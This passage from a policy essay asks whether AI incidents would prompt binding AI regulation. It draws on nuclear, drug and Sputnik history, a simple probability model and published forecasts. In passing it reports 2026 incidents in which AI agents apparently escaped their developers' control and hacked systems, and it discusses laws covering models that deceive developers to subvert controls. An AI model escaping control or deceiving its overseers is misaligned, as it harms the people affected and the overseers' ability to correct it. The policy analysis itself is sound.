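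Three cases are too few to show how often crises lead to rules, and WannaCry, the one most like an AI incident, is discouraging. But the advice to prepare is sound even if the prediction is wrong. Ready-made proposals also mattered in most of the American cases, from the 1962 drug amendments to the Oil Pollution Act.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two binding conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

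The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed strengthening an existing treaty on reactor safety, but in February 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration.

Chernobyl met five conditions that seem to help a disaster lead to an international agreement:

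- **Harm across borders.** Fallout reached much of Europe, whereas most of the damage from Fukushima was in Japan.
- **A clear cause.** Scientists could trace the radiation to one reactor.
- **An existing institution.** Both sides in the Cold War already belonged to the IAEA, which had nuclear experts and could draft a treaty.
- **Political interest in agreeing.** The Soviet Union needed to repair its reputation, and its neighbours wanted warning of any future accident.
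- **An available solution.** The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the two years before the accident.

Fukushima also had a clear cause and involved the same institution, but the notification treaty already existed, so the accident did not reveal such an obvious gap. Two accidents are too few to tell which conditions were essential.

The 1986 conventions also did little to limit the nuclear industry. They covered what governments should do after an accident, and a treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994. If AI follows the same pattern, the first international agreement after a disaster would probably require countries to report incidents, with limits on developers coming later or not at all.

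An AI incident could easily cross borders, but the prospects for a treaty are poor because there is no AI equivalent of the IAEA, and the United States and China may both see an advantage in continuing to develop frontier AI. The United States could still impose new limits through federal law, which requires neither China's consent nor an international institution.

Governments sometimes adopt binding limits without a disaster that has identifiable victims. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible. The chemical company DuPont came to support limits partly because it expected to sell substitutes. AI developers have no comparable product to sell in place of frontier models, so they have more reason to resist limits.

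### Whether people would recognise a warning

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that a sudden shock will make today's politically hopeless proposals viable. He compares such hopes to the Maginot Line. France built these fortifications in response to German aggression, but it had prepared for the wrong attack, and German forces bypassed them in 1940.

Some of Leicht's objections concern whether a useful shock will happen at all. Safeguards may stop minor misuse but not a determined, well-funded group, so the first serious harm could be very large. Job losses could build up through slightly fewer vacancies each year, with no single event to report. Leicht also expects near misses to attract little attention.

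The events of 2026 only partly support this. Minor incidents occurred, but in companies' own tests and training rather than through criminal misuse. The July breach and Claude Mythos Preview made national news, but neither led to a binding federal rule. The thalidomide case shows that a near miss can contribute to a strict law, although the drug harmed thousands of people abroad.

A near miss can also reassure people. After Three Mile Island, supporters of nuclear power pointed out that the containment building had held. People who already think frontier AI is dangerous may see an escaped agent as evidence of worse to come, while others may see a software fault that engineers found and fixed. Advocates of binding limits therefore have to explain the danger before an incident happens, or most people will have no reason to see it as a warning.

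Leicht's prediction that a shock could draw attention to the wrong issue has held up well. Deepfakes, his example, led to a federal law that barely affects frontier developers. In the 2026 election, voters seem to have been more concerned about data centres than about models escaping control.

His claim that there may be only one effective shock is less convincing. He argues that after the first one, politicians will have taken sides and will be harder to persuade. But Congress strengthened drug regulation after both the sulfanilamide and thalidomide disasters, and the first law made the second easier to design. AI could still differ if the parties adopt fixed positions, as they have on guns.

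### Causes, evidence and blame

Investigators may struggle to establish that AI caused a disaster. If the electricity failed in several cities, engineers might first suspect faulty equipment, then an ordinary cyberattack, and only months later discover that the attackers had relied on an AI model. By then Congress might already have passed a law on power-grid security. Leicht expects the same problem with an engineered disease, since people were still disputing the origin of COVID-19 years after it appeared.

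The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction. When asked how AI might cause major harm, forecasters most often mentioned cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. An accident involving a system that openly uses AI would be easier to attribute to AI than an attack by hackers who hide their methods.

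Developers also hold much of the evidence, including records of what a model did and what their staff knew, but publishing those records could expose them to lawsuits or regulation. OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the July breach. A less open company might have delayed doing so. If somebody had run a downloaded model on private computers, there might have been no developer records to search.

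The response would also depend on whether a person had misused the model or the developer had lost control of it. If criminals used AI to attack a hospital, legislators could blame the criminals and pay for better hospital security. The developer would be a more obvious target for regulation if an AI agent attacked the hospital without instructions. So although misuse may be easier to explain to voters, it may be less likely to lead to limits on developers.

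### Responses that speed up development

A shock can also lead a government to promote a technology. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It harmed nobody, but many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind in science and missiles. President Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA 298 days later, and a law funding science education five weeks after that. A Republican president and a Democratic Congress were in office throughout.

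An AI attack by a foreign government, or a sudden Chinese lead in AI, could lead Congress to pay for more computing power and faster military use of AI, and to see limits on American companies as helping a rival. Even a failure by an American company could prompt some of this if politicians concluded that better AI was the best defence against dangerous AI.

The government could also expand its security powers, as it did after September 11. In November 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer called for more staff and money for CISA, the federal agency that helps protect power grids and hospitals from hackers. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, another of his bills would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Neither measure would limit American developers.

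However, security powers and limits on developers can go together. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would combine them by making the National Security Agency's review of new models compulsory. An incident that alarms defence officials may therefore help supporters of regulation more than the Sputnik comparison suggests, but it would give much of the oversight to an agency that works largely in secret.

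### What incident reporting would change

Earlier reporting of incidents would help officials connect a harm to AI while the public was still paying attention. But *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the reporting rules in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly apply only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a frontier model's weights does not count as a critical safety incident unless somebody suffers harm as a result.

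SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, even without confirmed harm. But the law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its July test to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion applied and whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deception.

The EU has a partial remedy. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the European Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a frontier model as reportable incidents. OpenAI has signed a code of practice with similar wording. Neither the guidelines nor the code is binding, and both seem better suited to an attack on a model than to an attack by one.

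Gomez and colleagues devised and tested eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An incident would trigger a response immediately, whether or not anyone had been hurt, if an AI helped with biological or chemical weapons, its weights were stolen or its developer lost control of it. The World Health Organization similarly requires notification of even a single case of smallpox. The July breach would probably have met the loss-of-control criterion.

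Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to ten incidents and judged that five warranted an international response, two an alert and three neither. One of the three was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Because Gomez and colleagues chose and judged the incidents themselves, the exercise is better evidence of gaps in the rules than of whether their own alternative would work.

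The proposal to group related incidents may be especially useful. European financial firms already have to combine computer failures that share a cause when deciding whether to report them. A similar rule for AI could have treated the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026 as one pattern. In Jones and Baumgartner's friction model, government acts when old and new signals together exceed a threshold, and grouping the reports would make the accumulated pressure easier to see.

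An agency also needs the power to act on what it learns. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, explaining why the model is safe. If they discovered an event that weakened a claim in this document, they would have to report it within 24 hours. A federal agency could then investigate and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

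These powers resemble those of the agencies that regulate nuclear plants and aviation. If Congress had granted them before July 2026, the government could have imposed binding requirements after the breach without a new law. However, Ortega limits the proposal to publicly released models, and an unreleased model did most of the hacking in July, so the rules would also have to cover internal use.

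### The proposals available after an incident

If Congress had to act quickly, it could draw on several drafts besides the FRONTIER and Kill Switch acts, including one Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Anthropic's draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours about an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

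Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only to prevent a foreseeable catastrophe in the near future, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act sets a similar threshold but would let the commerce secretary issue the order. Anthropic's draft would make the department ask a federal judge in Washington for the order, and would bar other agencies from suspending the model. These limits would protect companies from hasty decisions but could delay action in an emergency.

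Judging by the available proposals, an incident would most likely lead to a moderate law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that the strictest state bills on frontier models have failed while more moderate ones have passed. Members of Congress have also proposed bans and pauses, but these have had less time to build support. A terrible incident could build support for stricter rules, as happened when the sulfanilamide deaths led Congress to add a licensing rule that the drafters had thought impossible.

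### A small calculation

A simple model helps compare an incident with an election as a source of binding rules. Let λ be the average number of serious AI incidents per year and q the chance that any one of them leads to a binding federal rule. If incidents occur independently and q stays the same, the chance of at least one such rule within T years is:

P = 1 − exp(−λqT)

Incidents that lead to a rule occur at a rate of λq per year, so the chance of at least one in T years is P = 1 − exp(−λqT). If, for illustration, there is one incident every two years on average (λ = 0.5), each has a one-in-five chance of leading to a rule (q = 0.2), and the period is two years (T = 2), then P is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 percent. The model ignores the time it takes to enact a law, so it overstates the chance of one within a short period.

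The chance that an election leads to a binding rule is the chance of turnover multiplied by the chance that the new majority enacts one. For example, a forecaster in October 2026 might give Democrats an 80 percent chance of winning Congress, and a Democratic Congress a 15 percent chance of enacting a rule in its two-year term without a new incident. The combined chance would be 12 percent, and the rule could not come before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. After that, no general election can change who governs until January 2029, but an incident can happen on any day.

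With these inputs, an incident is the more likely trigger, but raising the 15 percent to 25 percent would put the election slightly ahead. The comparison also treats the two as separate, but the response to an incident depends partly on who is in power. After mass shootings, for example, Republican legislatures loosened gun laws while Democratic ones did not.

The table shows the chance of a binding rule within two years if q is instead 0.1 under a Republican Congress and 0.3 under a Democratic one.

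| Incidents per year (λ) | Republican Congress (q = 0.1) | Democratic Congress (q = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 18% | 45% |

With one incident every two years, the election raises the chance of a rule from 10 to 26 percent, even if the new majority would never act without an incident. Without incidents, the election adds nothing by this route, so it would be misleading to credit the whole 26 percent to either cause. There is also a 15 percent chance that Democrats act without a new incident. If the two routes are independent, the combined chance of a rule is 37 percent.

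The gap between the parties may be smaller than in the table, because President Trump can veto a bill whichever party controls Congress. Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain for this reason. If his opposition kept q at 0.15 under a Democratic Congress, the chance in the third row would be 14 percent instead of 26 percent.

### What five incidents reveal

The hardest input to estimate is q. Five AI incidents or groups of incidents became public between July and September 2026: the July breach and the four that followed it at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. None had led to a binding federal rule by early December, but that does not show that q is zero.

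Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a probability from a few trials. If an outcome has occurred s times in n trials, the estimated chance that it will occur next time is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Let q be the chance that an incident leads to binding rules. After five incidents that led to none, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate for q of 1/7, or about 14 percent. This formula assumes at the start that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Under that assumption, there is still a 5 percent chance that q is above 39 percent. If q were 30 percent, five incidents in a row would lead to no binding rules about one time in six.

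Even this estimate overstates how much the five incidents reveal, because it counts them as separate trials. They became public within about ten weeks, while the same Congress was considering the same bills. Counting them as one trial raises the estimate to 1/3. That trial may not be over. The Oil Pollution Act became law 512 days after the Exxon Valdez spill, so a law passed in 2027 could still be a response to the July breach.

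The next incident may also differ from the first five. q will rise with each incident that Congress ignores if legislators' frustration builds, and fall if people get used to escaped agents. A disaster with many deaths would be so unlike the events of 2026 that they would be little help in predicting the response. The drug and oil laws may then be better guides, although they are also a selective sample.

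### Published forecasts

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, before the July breach, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about the chance of an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70 percent, and the public 35 percent. Both experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035.

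Combining the experts' two answers gives about a 31 percent chance of such a disaster by 2035, equivalent to a λ of roughly 0.04 a year. The conversion is rough because the risk may rise as AI improves. At that rate, the chance of getting a binding rule this way within two years would be about 8 percent, even if every such disaster led to one. Someone who thinks Congress will act only after a disaster on this scale has little reason to expect a binding rule from the Congress elected in 2026.

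Smaller incidents could matter more than major disasters, even if each has little chance of leading to a rule, because they are far more common. Suppose, again for illustration, that there are two smaller incidents a year, each with a 3 percent chance of leading to a rule, and that major disasters occur at a rate of 0.04 a year, each with a 70 percent chance. The chance of a rule within two years is then about 16 percent, and smaller incidents account for roughly two-thirds of it.

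The panel also considered whether the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25 percent chance by 2028 and 50 percent by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. A single order of this kind would also not be a lasting rule for all developers.

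Forecasts of American legislation are less informative. In November 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* (2024) showed a 5 percent chance of a federal bill before 2026, but only weeks remained. In May, before Trump's June order and the July breach, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, showed a 26 percent chance for 2026. That question covered executive orders as well as laws, and a minor new safety requirement on any company that develops or deploys AI could have been enough for a yes.

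Whether an incident leads to binding limits can depend as much on how those limits are defined as on what happens. For example, a RAND Forecasting Initiative question about substantive AI regulation excluded executive orders and new agency rules under existing law. By that definition, most of the binding rules that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted after Three Mile Island would not have counted.
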